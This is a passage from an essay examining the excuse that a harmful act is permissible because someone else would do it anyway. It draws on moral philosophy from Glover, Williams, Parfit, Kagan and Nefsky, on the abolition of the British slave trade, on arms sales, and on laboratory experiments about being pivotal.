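The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) used replaceability to argue that people can do less good than they think. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, he imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. Many people want jobs like that, so if she turned it down, the charity would hire someone almost as good, who might save nine. Her taking the job would therefore save one extra life a week. If she took a lucrative job instead and gave most of her pay to charity, hardly anyone who might have taken that job in her place would have done the same.

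MacAskill then applied the same reasoning to harmful jobs. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she displaces someone who would probably have caused at least as much pollution and given away far less money. MacAskill thinks she can do more good this way than in a harmless job with lower pay, as long as she causes no more harm than her replacement would have. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler's case depends on his having deliberately done less harm than his replacement would have, which an engineer who works just as hard as the next applicant would does not do.

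The argument also depends on how much of the work would happen anyway. MacAskill uses two figures for this, neither of them measured. In the first, the charity's second choice does nine tenths as much good as Sophie, so she accounts for one life a week. But when he estimates the overall advantage of earning to give, he assumes that half the benefit of a charity job would happen without her, which would make her share five lives a week.

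Comparing yourself with a single replacement is also too simple, because that person has left, or turned down, another job, which somebody else then fills, and so on. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect and argues that a proper estimate has to include every step in the chain. If an engineer refuses a job at one AI lab and the lab hires from a competitor, the competitor now has a vacancy. The chain ends when somebody comes in from outside the field or an employer gives up looking. The market formula applies again, with salaries as the price. At the elasticities used above, each engineer who leaves the field reduces the number working in it by a third of a person, even if the employer soon fills that engineer's post.

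Todd and MacAskill co-founded the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, which in its early days sometimes used replaceability as a partial defense of harmful jobs. Todd apologized for this in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). Readers had been using the idea to dismiss the harm they would do in one job or the good they could do in another. Todd replied that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm." He still thought the basic argument was sound, but it shows only that a person's real impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller.

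Todd pointed out that an employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, and that the top candidate is often much better than the next one. People usually raise the second point about charities, but it applies equally to dangerous work. A brilliant engineer who believes AI research is moving too fast should expect a replacement to be slower, which is a reason to stay away. Taking a harmful job can also encourage other people to take one, so joining may do harm beyond the difference between one applicant's work and the next's.

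### What an actor can know about r

Todd advised applicants to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. They can also find out how long the last vacancy stayed open. A company can check how close its competitors are to the same product and what happened when a similar firm dropped out. A country has very few comparable cases to learn from.

Even after one actor stands aside, it may be impossible to tell how much others did in response. Prest and colleagues point out that if a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on the other side of the world pumps half a barrel more in response, nobody can observe the connection, so they have to rely on models. Oil has a world price and decades of data. Anyone estimating r for AI research has much less to work with and is unlikely to be able to tell 0.9 from 0.99, although in the example above that difference reduces the harm averted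 from 11.8 to 3.

Leaving out the date can also make r look high. Suppose that once one developer stops, the chance of someone else doing the same work is 10 percent a year, the rate Clancy tried for an important idea. A replacement is then certain in the long run, so r is 1. But the average wait is about ten years, and at 4 units of harm per year, the delay alone averts 40 of the original 100 units. If "it will happen anyway" means "eventually," the effect of quitting appears in d, where it is easier to overlook, rather than in r.

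People who want to go ahead have a reason to choose a high figure for how much others would replace, because it makes their own part look small. Gloucester Resources argued that others would dig the same amount of coal if it did not, and also that the world needed its coal for steel. The first argument weakened the second, because the more easily others could supply the coal, the less the world needed this mine. A technology company is in a similar position when it tells investors that nobody else has a team like its own and tells critics that a competitor would do the same thing next month. Other businesses have a reason to prefer a low figure, such as one that sells carbon credits for closing oil wells and would like people to believe that nobody replaces the oil.

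Honest people who go ahead will tend to overestimate r as well. Suppose a hundred engineers think a project is harmful and would join only if they were almost certain to be replaced. Each makes an unbiased guess at r, some too high and some too low. Only those with high guesses take the jobs, so the people building the technology will, on average, have overestimated how replaceable they are.

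## Whether an act is excused because it changes nothing

Even if somebody else would immediately do exactly the same harm, the conclusion "so I may do it" still depends on the principle that an act is permissible if it changes nothing. Philosophers have argued about that principle for half a century, mostly through invented cases, because nobody can be sure in a real case that the outcome would be the same.

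### The scientist and the bandits

Much of the debate goes back to "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover. The paper, cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), describes a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would take the job if he refused it. People at the time used the same argument to defend British arms sales to South Africa. Glover points out that if this is a good defense, it is hard to think of a wicked act it would not excuse, since someone else will always apply to be a hired killer or a police torturer. Few people would accept the argument from a torturer, but a consequentialist, who judges acts entirely by their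 consequences, has trouble explaining what is wrong with it.

Glover first addresses a claim that is easily confused with the scientist's, that one person's part is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has hurt no one, although every bowl is empty. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, an act too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm it adds to, which he calls the principle of divisibility. Each bandit has done a hundredth of the damage, which is one whole lunch, the same as the week before.

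Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2019) include a student's doubt about this. Everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog, but one person's share can be so small that counting it hardly shows that anyone did wrong. The principle also doesn't answer the weapons scientist. If one bandit stayed home and another took his place, the villagers would lose just as many beans.

A common retort is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this fails because the answer depends on how one describes "the same". If every biologist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But the scientist's act is more exactly "taking a weapons job that an equally good biologist would otherwise take", and if everybody in that position did so, things would be no worse than they are. Leaving other people's behavior out of the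 description avoids this result but can lead to disaster. For example, a country might disarm because the world would be better if all countries did, and a neighbor that had kept its weapons could then destroy it.

Glover has more faith in checking whether the outcome is the same once all the effects are counted. If the scientist refuses the job, he could look for more useful work, while the person who would take his place is probably not choosing work for its usefulness. Refusing on principle may slightly damage the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against that research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can without getting fired, he will be lying every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

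Some of these side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When a small party loses votes, more of its supporters decide that voting for it is pointless, so it loses more. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. One refusal could likewise make the next one easier, until the laboratory had trouble filling the post. Usually nobody can tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, but a consequentialist has to give the possibility of one some weight.

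All of this disputes the premise and leaves the moral step alone. Glover admits that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might find that the side effects favor taking the job. Where they are too weak to defeat the argument, he thinks people should accept it rather than look for an absolute prohibition. His view therefore doesn't block the step from "no difference" to "permitted". It makes honest uses of the step rare, at the cost of allowing that a torturer whose replacement would be just as cruel may have done nothing wrong. Glover also thinks that people who accept the argument in a particular case should sometimes keep quiet about it, presumably because others would abuse it. (He put this conclusion at the very end of the paper and joked that he was hiding it there.)

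### George and his integrity

Bernard Williams thought this reasoning leaves out something important. In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The older man replies that the job will then go to someone without scruples, who will probably advance the research faster.

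George's case is harder than that of Glover's scientist because George's refusal would make things a little worse. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, will tell him to take the job and will think the answer obvious. Williams traces this to what he calls negative responsibility, the view that if only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. The utilitarian counts George's opposition to chemical weapons as one satisfaction among many, and another man's enthusiasm for them is enough to make taking the job the better option. Williams objects that this opposition may be part of what George's life is about, and that demanding he set it aside whenever other people's plans change the calculation is "an attack on his integrity".

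Williams did not think integrity settles every case. He also imagined Jim, a traveler in South America who meets an army captain holding twenty prisoners. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will free the rest. If he refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was wrong about George but probably, though not obviously, right about Jim.

Glover answered that people like George protect their own moral purity while others suffer for it. Williams had expected the charge of squeamishness and thought it could persuade only those who already treat their moral feelings as mere discomfort, rather than as a sign that something is wrong. Glover grants that such feelings can be a sign but says they can also mislead. An atheist who went to church every week as a child may feel guilty about lying in bed on Sunday, and he is right to ignore the guilt. Glover also suspects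 that we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot a prisoner and still think he should have done it.

Integrity does block the step for George, but only because he objects to the work. His rival doesn't object, so integrity gives him no reason to turn the job down. If scruples were all that made the job wrong, the people with the fewest scruples would have the best claim to it, which seems backwards. Williams explained well why a person need not act as an instrument of the general good, but he was not offering a rule about who may work on chemical weapons.

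### Two gunmen and a thousand torturers

A rule that also covered the rival would have to depend on something other than his conscience. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) looked for such a rule while still holding that consequences matter. He agreed that a person should sometimes consider whether others will do the job anyway. In his example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can raise the lift that will save them by standing on a platform. If four others are ready to do it, a fifth who joins them can claim a fifth of the credit, or twenty lives. But the fifth person could instead go elsewhere and save ten people who will otherwise die, which is clearly the better choice because the miners will live either way.

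The excuse is harder to defend in cases of harm. Parfit imagines that X and Y both shoot him, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, given the other. If only the effects of each single act count, neither man did wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. He concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

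Parfit then has to say who belongs to the set. He counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which here is X and Y. This excludes Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the death, even though Parfit would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. In another case, X has tricked Parfit into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y knows this, and saves someone else's life in a way that unavoidably kills Parfit at once and without pain. If X had not poisoned Parfit, Y would not have killed him, so X alone could have prevented the death. The smallest group is therefore just X, and Y did what he ought to have done.

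This rule blocks the step for the two gunmen, but it fits the weapons scientist badly. Both gunmen fired, whereas the scientist's replacement has only applied for a job. Suppose also that the laboratory would hire anyone qualified, and that no other laboratory would do the work. Its director could then have prevented the harm single-handedly by closing it. The smallest group is therefore just the director, which excludes the scientist as it did Y. A rule that included him would have to count everybody who does some of the harmful work, and Parfit designed his to leave some of those people out.

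The rule does better with Parfit's famous case of the Harmless Torturers, which resembles the beans. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before.

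Parfit believed that pain can get worse by amounts too small to notice, in which case each torturer adds a great deal of suffering in total. But he preferred to rely on what the torturers do together, because of another version of the case. In this version, only one torturer acts, on a day when natural causes have already put every victim in about as much pain as five hundred turns of the switch would. He presses his button and adds what the five-hundred-and-first turn would have added. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong but knew many people who disagreed. For them, whether pressing the button is wrong depends on what caused the rest of the pain, even when the press has the same effect.

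### Taking part

The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for what a group does if they took part in it, whether or not the group would have managed without them. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, summarizes this view, which Kutz published in 2000. People take part in a joint project when they act with the intention of doing their part in it. They are then among its authors and can say "we did it". One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman could have saved the city by refusing to fly.

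Complicity of this kind doesn't excuse an act because it changes nothing, and it holds some people accountable whom Parfit's rule excuses. The scientist is accountable for the weapons because he works on them, while the disappointed applicant is not, however eager he was. George's rival has no scruples, but he is accountable too because he means to do his job. One problem is that accountability no longer depends on how much anyone could have changed, so Kutz needs another way to distinguish the chief chemist from the laboratory's cleaner. The view also depends heavily on intentions. It excuses a saboteur who takes the job to slow the research, since he isn't trying to do his part, and that seems right. But the same reasoning seems to excuse a driver who adds to the smog, since he isn't trying to take part in anything either.

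Nefsky, who teaches philosophy at the University of Toronto, has a deeper objection. She borrows another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people are suffering from thirst in a desert and ten thousand others each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The water will be shared equally among the thirsty, so one pint adds about a drop for each person, too little to feel. If a donor asks why she should bother, Kutz can answer that she would be doing her part in relieving their thirst. But the donor's worry was that her pint does nothing to relieve it, and if so, it is hard to see why adding it counts as doing her part. If it counts because it expresses concern, she could express concern equally well by holding up a banner and keeping the water. Nefsky concludes that a satisfactory answer has to show how the act itself could influence the outcome.

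Her objection is stronger against Kutz's view as a reason to join good projects than as an account of complicity in bad ones. The laboratory needs somebody to do the scientist's work, so his contribution isn't useless to it in the way that a single drop of water seems useless to the thirsty. The work he does is still his even though someone else was available to do it.

### Small chances and superfluous help

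Shelly Kagan thinks consequentialists don't need to appeal to groups or intentions, because an act that seems to make no difference often has a small chance of making a large one. Parfit had already used this point to defend voting. Suppose one vote has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit two hundred million Americans. The expected benefit of the vote is twice the average benefit to each of them, so voting is worthwhile if that average is more than half as large as the burden of voting.

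*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases don't affect his orders, but a shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm. The expected result of buying one chicken is one chicken's suffering (1/25 × 25), whatever the size of the crate. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not the shopper's place in line. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, even the fiftieth customer changed nothing, because he would also have ordered two crates after 66 sales.

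Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this use of expected consequences. According to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), he argues that a shopper may know about buffers in the supply chain, and that this would justify more confidence than the raw averages do that a single purchase is nowhere near a threshold.

If reliable informants tell a shopper exactly when the butcher orders and that 66 other people will buy chickens today, she knows that her purchase will not change the order. Kagan himself concedes that a consequentialist then has no objection to the purchase, apart from any influence on other people. Someone who would certainly be replaced is in the same position. Like Glover, Kagan has an answer only for people who are wrong or unsure about making no difference.

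Kagan also denies that a case like the Harmless Torturers is possible. If someone asks the victim after each switch whether he is in pain, he will say no at the start and yes at the end. His answer must change somewhere, so at least one switch must have made a difference he could feel. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, thinks that Nefsky has refuted Kagan's approach. One reason to doubt Kagan's argument is that, when a feeling is borderline, the victim could say no at one moment and yes at the next without any jump in the pain, much as people hesitate over whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

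Nefsky outlines a proposal in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that an act can help without making a difference. According to Fanciullo, her conditions are that the act must be one that could be part of what causes the outcome, and that when the person acts, it must still be possible that the outcome won't happen, at least partly because too few people do the same. Pouring in a pint meets these conditions because the people in the desert may go without relief for lack of water. Paying a parking meter for hours after six o'clock, when parking is free, does not meet them, because nobody could get a ticket then for putting in too few coins.

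If the same test applies to harm, the replacement excuse depends on whether the replacement is guaranteed. If every possible applicant is certain to say yes, the research can't fail for lack of a scientist, and the one who takes the job is as superfluous as the extra coins. But if some might refuse, the research could fail for lack of a scientist, so each person who accepts helps it proceed. This seems a sensible distinction, since replacements in real life are rarely guaranteed. But it means that Nefsky's account also fails to block the step when the premise is true without qualification.

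Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's test also counts acts that seem pointless. Suppose there are no other donors, only a machine that will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. One more pint would be useless either way, yet adding it appears to meet Nefsky's conditions. Nefsky could reply that a machine doesn't act, so the thirsty would not be suffering from a lack of acts. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines with a pint each, each as likely to contribute as the person it replaces. The water and the odds are the same as with human donors, so it would be odd if the donor had a good reason to give alongside people but none alongside machines.

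Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, uses a theory of causation to answer what he calls the inefficacy argument. He finds two meanings in "it makes no difference". People may mean that their act has no effect on the outcome. Gunnemyr thinks this is false, because the act brings the outcome closer to happening, or in his terms makes it more secure. One walker who cuts across a lawn doesn't ruin it, but after she has crossed, fewer other walkers are needed to ruin it. People may also mean that the outcome will happen whatever they do. That can be true, but Gunnemyr denies that it excuses them, because something can be a cause without deciding whether its effect happens. On his account, each of Parfit's torturers is a cause of the victims' pain.

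People therefore have a reason not to make a bad outcome more secure, provided that it might or might not happen within the range of possibilities that count, which Gunnemyr calls the relevant possibility horizon. This blocks the step if the other applicants' refusing is one of those possibilities, but not if their acceptance is a fixed fact. A defender of the excuse will insist that it is fixed, so whether the step is blocked depends largely on which possibilities count. Even when Gunnemyr's reason applies, the need to feed hungry children might outweigh it.

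### Wrongness, blame and profit

Whether an act is wrong, whether the person who did it is to blame, and whether he may keep what he earned are separate questions, and "it would have happened anyway" bears on each differently. It works as a defense against the charge of wrongdoing for people who, like Glover and Kagan, think that only outcomes matter and assess one act at a time. Anyone who thinks it matters what a person takes part in can reject that defense.

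Blame depends more on motives. Gunnemyr holds that people are to blame for an outcome if it happened partly because of a poor quality of will on their part, such as not caring enough about the victims. A would-be replacement's bad motives don't make those of the person who acts any better. On this view, a torturer who enjoys his work is to blame for the pain even if a dozen others wanted his job. A chemist who takes a weapons job to feed his family, honestly but mistakenly believing that another chemist would do the same work, may have acted wrongly but deserve little blame.

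The excuse is weakest as a defense of the scientist's profit. If he had refused, the victims would have suffered the same harm, but his salary would have gone to someone else, so he can't defend his right to the money by saying that his act changed nothing. A consequentialist would ask where the money can do the most good. That might be with the scientist's own family, though MacAskill's argument for taking a harmful job assumed that the graduate would give most of her pay away.

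Other people will ask whether anyone should profit from a wrong, even one that left the victim no worse off. An English court faced a version of this question in Keech v Sandford (1726). A trustee held the lease of Romford market on behalf of a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease for himself. The child lost nothing, since he could not have had the lease anyway, but the Lord Chancellor ordered the trustee to hand over both the lease and the profits. He feared that if trustees could keep such leases, few would be renewed for beneficiaries. Trustees have stricter duties than most employees, so the ruling doesn't show that the scientist must give up his pay. But the worry behind it also applies to him, because people who can profit from being replaceable have little reason to find out whether they are.

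## How the argument has been used to excuse harm

In the last quarter of the eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than any other country's ships. When campaigners asked Parliament to ban the trade, its defenders argued, among other things, that France and other countries would take over whatever share Britain gave up. Parliament eventually banned the trade anyway, so we can compare the defenders' prediction with what happened.

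### The slave trade debates

William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the House of Commons, answered this argument in his first major speech against the slave trade, in May 1789. He called it weak and absurd but admitted that many people relied on it. If it were sound, he said, it would equally prove that "we may rob, murder, and commit any crime" that somebody else would have committed in our place. He also disputed that the French would take up a trade Britain had just renounced, because he thought they were too enlightened to do so and would soon follow Britain's example.

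The prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, returned to the argument in April 1792. He mimicked opponents who claimed to care about Africa as much as anyone but wanted to wait because the French and the Dutch would not abolish the slave trade. Pitt replied that if every country waited for the others, the trade would never end. He added that other countries had a better excuse than Britain, since they could point to Britain as the biggest slave trader and ask, "Why should we abolish the slave-trade, when Great Britain has not abolished?"

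Pitt's reply is stronger than Wilberforce's because it doesn't assume that France would act morally. Each country continued its slave trade partly because the others did. A country that uses its rivals as an excuse therefore gives them the same excuse, and it should count this among the effects of continuing the trade.

The Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords let the matter drop. Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

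### What other countries did after 1807

SlaveVoyages, a database that historians have compiled from the records of tens of thousands of voyages, includes estimates of how many people each country's ships took from Africa:

| Flag | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 750,000 | 280,000 | 0 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 670,000 | 1,160,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Spain | under 10,000 | 170,000 | 400,000 |
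| France | 430,000 | 140,000 | 70,000 |
| All countries | 2,010,000 | 1,880,000 | 1,770,000 |

The figures seem at first to support the defenders of the slave trade. Britain had been responsible for more than a third of the trade before its ban, yet the total in the second quarter of the nineteenth century was only about 12 percent lower than before the ban. Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships together carried about a million more people in that quarter than in the last quarter of the eighteenth century. That increase was larger than the total number of people British ships had carried in the earlier period.

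But most of these extra captives went to Brazil and Cuba, whose sugar and coffee plantations were expanding quickly, partly because revolution had ruined the plantations of Haiti, previously the world's leading producer of both crops. Planters in Brazil and Cuba would have bought more people whatever Parliament did. Britain's own Caribbean colonies, which had been the British traders' main customers, largely stopped receiving captives because Parliament had banned the imports as well as the voyages. If the trade had stayed legal, British ships would probably have gone on supplying Jamaica and might have competed for Cuba's business too. Comparing the later total with the earlier one therefore understates what the ban prevented. On the other hand, sugar that Jamaica no longer grew left more of the market to Cuba, so there was probably some partial replacement, as in oil markets, but the table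 alone doesn't show how much.

Wilberforce was wrong about France, at least in the short run. Napoleon restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, and French ships carried slaves illegally until about 1831. The defenders were also wrong, since French ships never came close to replacing British ones.

The total also reflects Britain's efforts to stop other countries' trade after it had ended its own, by treaty where possible and otherwise by force. Its navy patrolled the African coast and freed roughly 150,000 people. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, 1999) estimates that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years, counting both lost business and naval spending, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. In 1850 British warships seized slave ships in Brazilian ports. Brazil's government then began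 to enforce its own ban on the trade, which it had ignored for almost twenty years. The number of captives arriving in Brazil fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to a few thousand in 1851. The trade to Cuba ended in the 1860s.

People who said that other countries would continue the slave trade had treated this as fixed. Britain spent sixty years changing it, which would have been much harder to do, or even propose, while its own merchants were still trading slaves. Few actors have that kind of power, though. Britain had the world's strongest navy, and an engineer who turns down a job has nothing comparable. The campaign was also slow, and ships took around three million more people from Africa after 1807.

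### Arms sales

Since Glover wrote about arms sales to South Africa, British politicians have defended other sales in the same way. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) notes that Tony Blair, as prime minister in 2002, and Boris Johnson, as foreign secretary in 2016, both argued that if Britain stopped supplying arms, somebody else would.

Members of Parliament wanted Britain to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because its forces had allegedly used imported weapons to commit war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson told them that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries" with far fewer scruples about humanitarian law (quoted in Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*).

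Johnson claimed that other Western countries would step in quickly and with fewer scruples, and both claims are doubtful. Other countries can supply ammunition fairly quickly, but an air force that flies British-built aircraft depends on the manufacturer for parts and technicians, and it needs years to switch to another supplier. Germany suspended arms exports to Saudi Arabia in late 2018 and then spent several years blocking a sale of Typhoon fighters that Britain wanted to make, so at least one other Western country was more reluctant than Britain. Johnson might still have been right about some weapons and some suppliers, but he would have had to go through them case by case.

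### An argument that fits any profitable harm

Businesspeople and officials have made this argument about very different acts. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who hid huge losses at the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it." Falk and colleagues take the remark from a book of interviews with corporate criminals. They also cite interviews with German doctors who had selected prisoners for the gas chambers at Auschwitz. The doctors commonly justified this by saying that the "horrible machinery would go on" whether or not any one of them took part.

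Many of these people may well have been right that someone would have replaced them. But as Glover saw with his hired killers, the excuse is available for any act, however bad, if someone else is willing to do it, so by itself it can't distinguish an acceptable trade from an atrocity. It also becomes more plausible as standards fall, because the more people are willing to do something terrible, the more confidently each can say that another would have done it.

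Defenders of the argument can answer that nobody serious offers it alone. Johnson added that the other suppliers would be less careful, and Barnett and colleagues add that full automation will make people much better off. Once the argument includes a claim about the outcome, it no longer justifies every act, and comparing automation with the slave trade does not show whether automation is harmful.

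This is a fair reply, but the argument then depends almost entirely on the added claim, which is easy to make. From 1788 British law limited how many captives a ship could carry for its size, so a British slave trader could have said, perhaps truthfully, that the same people would suffer more on a foreign ship. Hardly anyone now would think that this justified his voyage.

### When one person is enough to cause the harm

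Politicians and executives might say that someone else would do the same thing anyway only after deciding to act for other reasons. To test whether the argument changes what people do, economists have given volunteers a choice between taking money and preventing some harm. They vary how likely each volunteer is to be pivotal, meaning that the volunteer's choice alone changes the outcome.

In one experiment that Falk and colleagues ran in Bonn, 124 volunteers, mostly students, each decided alone whether to take 10 euros. If they took it, a healthy young mouse would die. They had watched a video of mice being gassed. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who took the money got 10 euros, but if even one person took it, all eight mice would die. Among those deciding alone, 46 percent took the money. In the groups, 59 percent did, with at least one person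 in every group, so all the mice died.

A short calculation gives the reason. Let the value of 10 euros to someone be 1, let *c* be how much the deaths of the mice would bother them on the same scale, and let *p* be the chance that they are pivotal, meaning that all seven others refuse. Someone who takes the money ends up with 1 − *c*. Someone who refuses saves the mice with probability *p* and otherwise bears the moral cost for nothing, so on average they end up with −(1 − *p*)*c*. Taking the money is at least as good when

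*c* ≤ 1/*p*

Someone who is certain that their choice decides whether the mice die takes the money only if the deaths bother them no more than losing 10 euros would. If they think there is a one in four chance that their choice is decisive, they take it even if the deaths bother them up to four times as much. Willingness to take the money can spread through a group. When a few people who care little about mice take it, everyone else's choice is less likely to be decisive. People who care slightly more then have less reason to refuse, and if they take the money too, the remaining people have even less reason to refuse.

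The volunteers' choices fit this account, since those who thought their choice was unlikely to decide the outcome took the money much more often. Falk and colleagues estimated from the guesses and choices that only about 9 percent would have killed eight mice for 10 euros if the decision had been theirs alone, and that about 14 percent would have refused however unlikely their choice was to matter.

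They then repeated the experiment with a choice between 10 euros for oneself and 15 euros for a charity that helps children with cancer. Forty percent of people deciding alone kept the money, compared with 58 percent in groups where one selfish choice canceled everyone's donation. When the groups made the same choice again, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone. In a version where people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices, nearly everybody took the money once someone else had. Only 2 of the 30 groups saved their donation.

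The volunteers were more replaceable than they believed, and some of them refused the money partly because of this mistake. In the simultaneous groups, 42 percent of people chose to donate, so the chance that seven others would all do so, making a volunteer's own choice pivotal, was about 0.2 percent. Nearly everyone guessed higher, and onlookers with nothing to gain from the choice made similar guesses. This is evidence against the idea that the volunteers persuaded themselves they were not pivotal so that they could take the money.

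There are two reasons to be cautious about the mouse experiment. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without it, though the volunteers learned this only afterwards. Also, someone in a group may take the money because it seems unfair to get nothing while others profit. Falk and colleagues mention this motive, but their design can't separate it from the thought that refusing is useless.

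### The dispute about markets

Falk and Szech had used the same kind of mice in a much better-known study from 2013, which they took as evidence that markets erode moral values. In that study, 46 percent of people deciding alone would let a mouse die for 10 euros, but 72 percent of sellers bargaining with a buyer would do so for that much or less.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people deciding alone had chosen once, while the buyers and sellers had bargained ten times. They ran all four combinations, using up to 20 Swiss francs for the participants against a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table gives the share of participants willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less at least once:

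| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

Comparing one individual round with ten market rounds reproduces the original result almost exactly. When the number of rounds is equal, the market makes no significant difference. People who get ten chances to behave badly are more likely to do so at least once. A critique with the same title as the 2013 article, *Morals and Markets*, similarly objects that Falk and Szech changed more than one thing at a time, and adds that a laboratory can hardly reproduce a market or measure moral decline.

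The dispute is not over, because Ziegler and colleagues also kept the number of rounds equal and did find that people behaved somewhat worse in a simple market than alone. But the dispute matters less for the replacement excuse than it seems to, because neither the buyer nor the seller bargaining over a mouse can be replaced, so either can save it by refusing. To test the excuse in a market, an experimenter has to let somebody else make the deal when a trader refuses.

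### When anyone can take over the trade

Ziegler and colleagues built such a market at the University of Amsterdam. Five buyers and five sellers traded imaginary goods for real profits, and each trade canceled a donation of 1.50 euros to UNICEF, enough to vaccinate two children against measles. The first trades together earned the buyer and seller more than the canceled donation, but profits shrank as trading went on, and the last trades left them only 20 cents to share.

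In one version, each person could trade a single unit, and in another, up to three. If someone held back in either of these markets, nobody else could make their trades for them, so some donations were safe. In the third version, any trader could make all fifteen possible trades, so the others could make any trade that one person refused.

| Most units one person could trade | Share of possible trades made | Share of people who tried to make the least profitable trades |
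|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 16% |
| 3 | 78% | 32% |
| 15 (no effective limit) | 99% | 83% |

Deciding alone, only 9 percent of the people in the unlimited market would cancel a donation for 20 cents.

Even among the half of traders who had put the higher value on the donations beforehand, 72 percent tried to make the worst trades, so the result did not come from a few unscrupulous traders making all the trades that the others refused. Ziegler and colleagues also formed groups of people whose concern for the donations was close to average, and those groups made 99.8 percent of the possible trades.

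The best evidence that replaceability caused the behavior comes from a further experiment that varied the traders' expectations while keeping the rules the same. Before one of the late trades, some participants saw figures from an earlier session where most people had tried to trade at that point, and others saw figures from a session where nobody had. Among participants whose turn it was to make the first offers, 70 percent of the first group tried to trade, compared with 44 percent of the second.

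Each trader in the unlimited market could truthfully say that refusing would have saved almost nothing. But this was true largely because the other nine were acting on the same thought. Most of them would not have canceled a donation for such a small profit if the outcome had depended on them. A high degree of replacement in such a market therefore doesn't show that the others are callous, though the participants seem to have assumed it did. After trading in the two markets that allowed several units each, they overestimated how selfish the others were. One wrote afterwards that the selfishness had almost made them cry.

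Ziegler and colleagues suggest limiting how much each trader can sell, because anyone who refuses a sale then knows that no one else will make it. They doubt that removing one bad company helps much when others can take its place, and give the breakup of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, as an example.

### Whether disapproval weakens the excuse

The traders still thought the trades were wrong. Ziegler and colleagues asked them to guess how most people in their session would rate canceling a donation for 1 euro, and paid them for correct guesses. On average, the answers were no better than "somewhat socially inappropriate," and they did not differ significantly between the markets. People in the unlimited market canceled donations for about 10 cents, even though they believed others would disapprove of doing it for 1 euro.

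This result is hard to square with a series of experiments in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023), which tested whether people are more likely to act selfishly when a competitor will make the deal if they don't. An early version of the paper (2017) reported that people did not use this excuse where a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but tended to use it where there was no such norm. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir conclude only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

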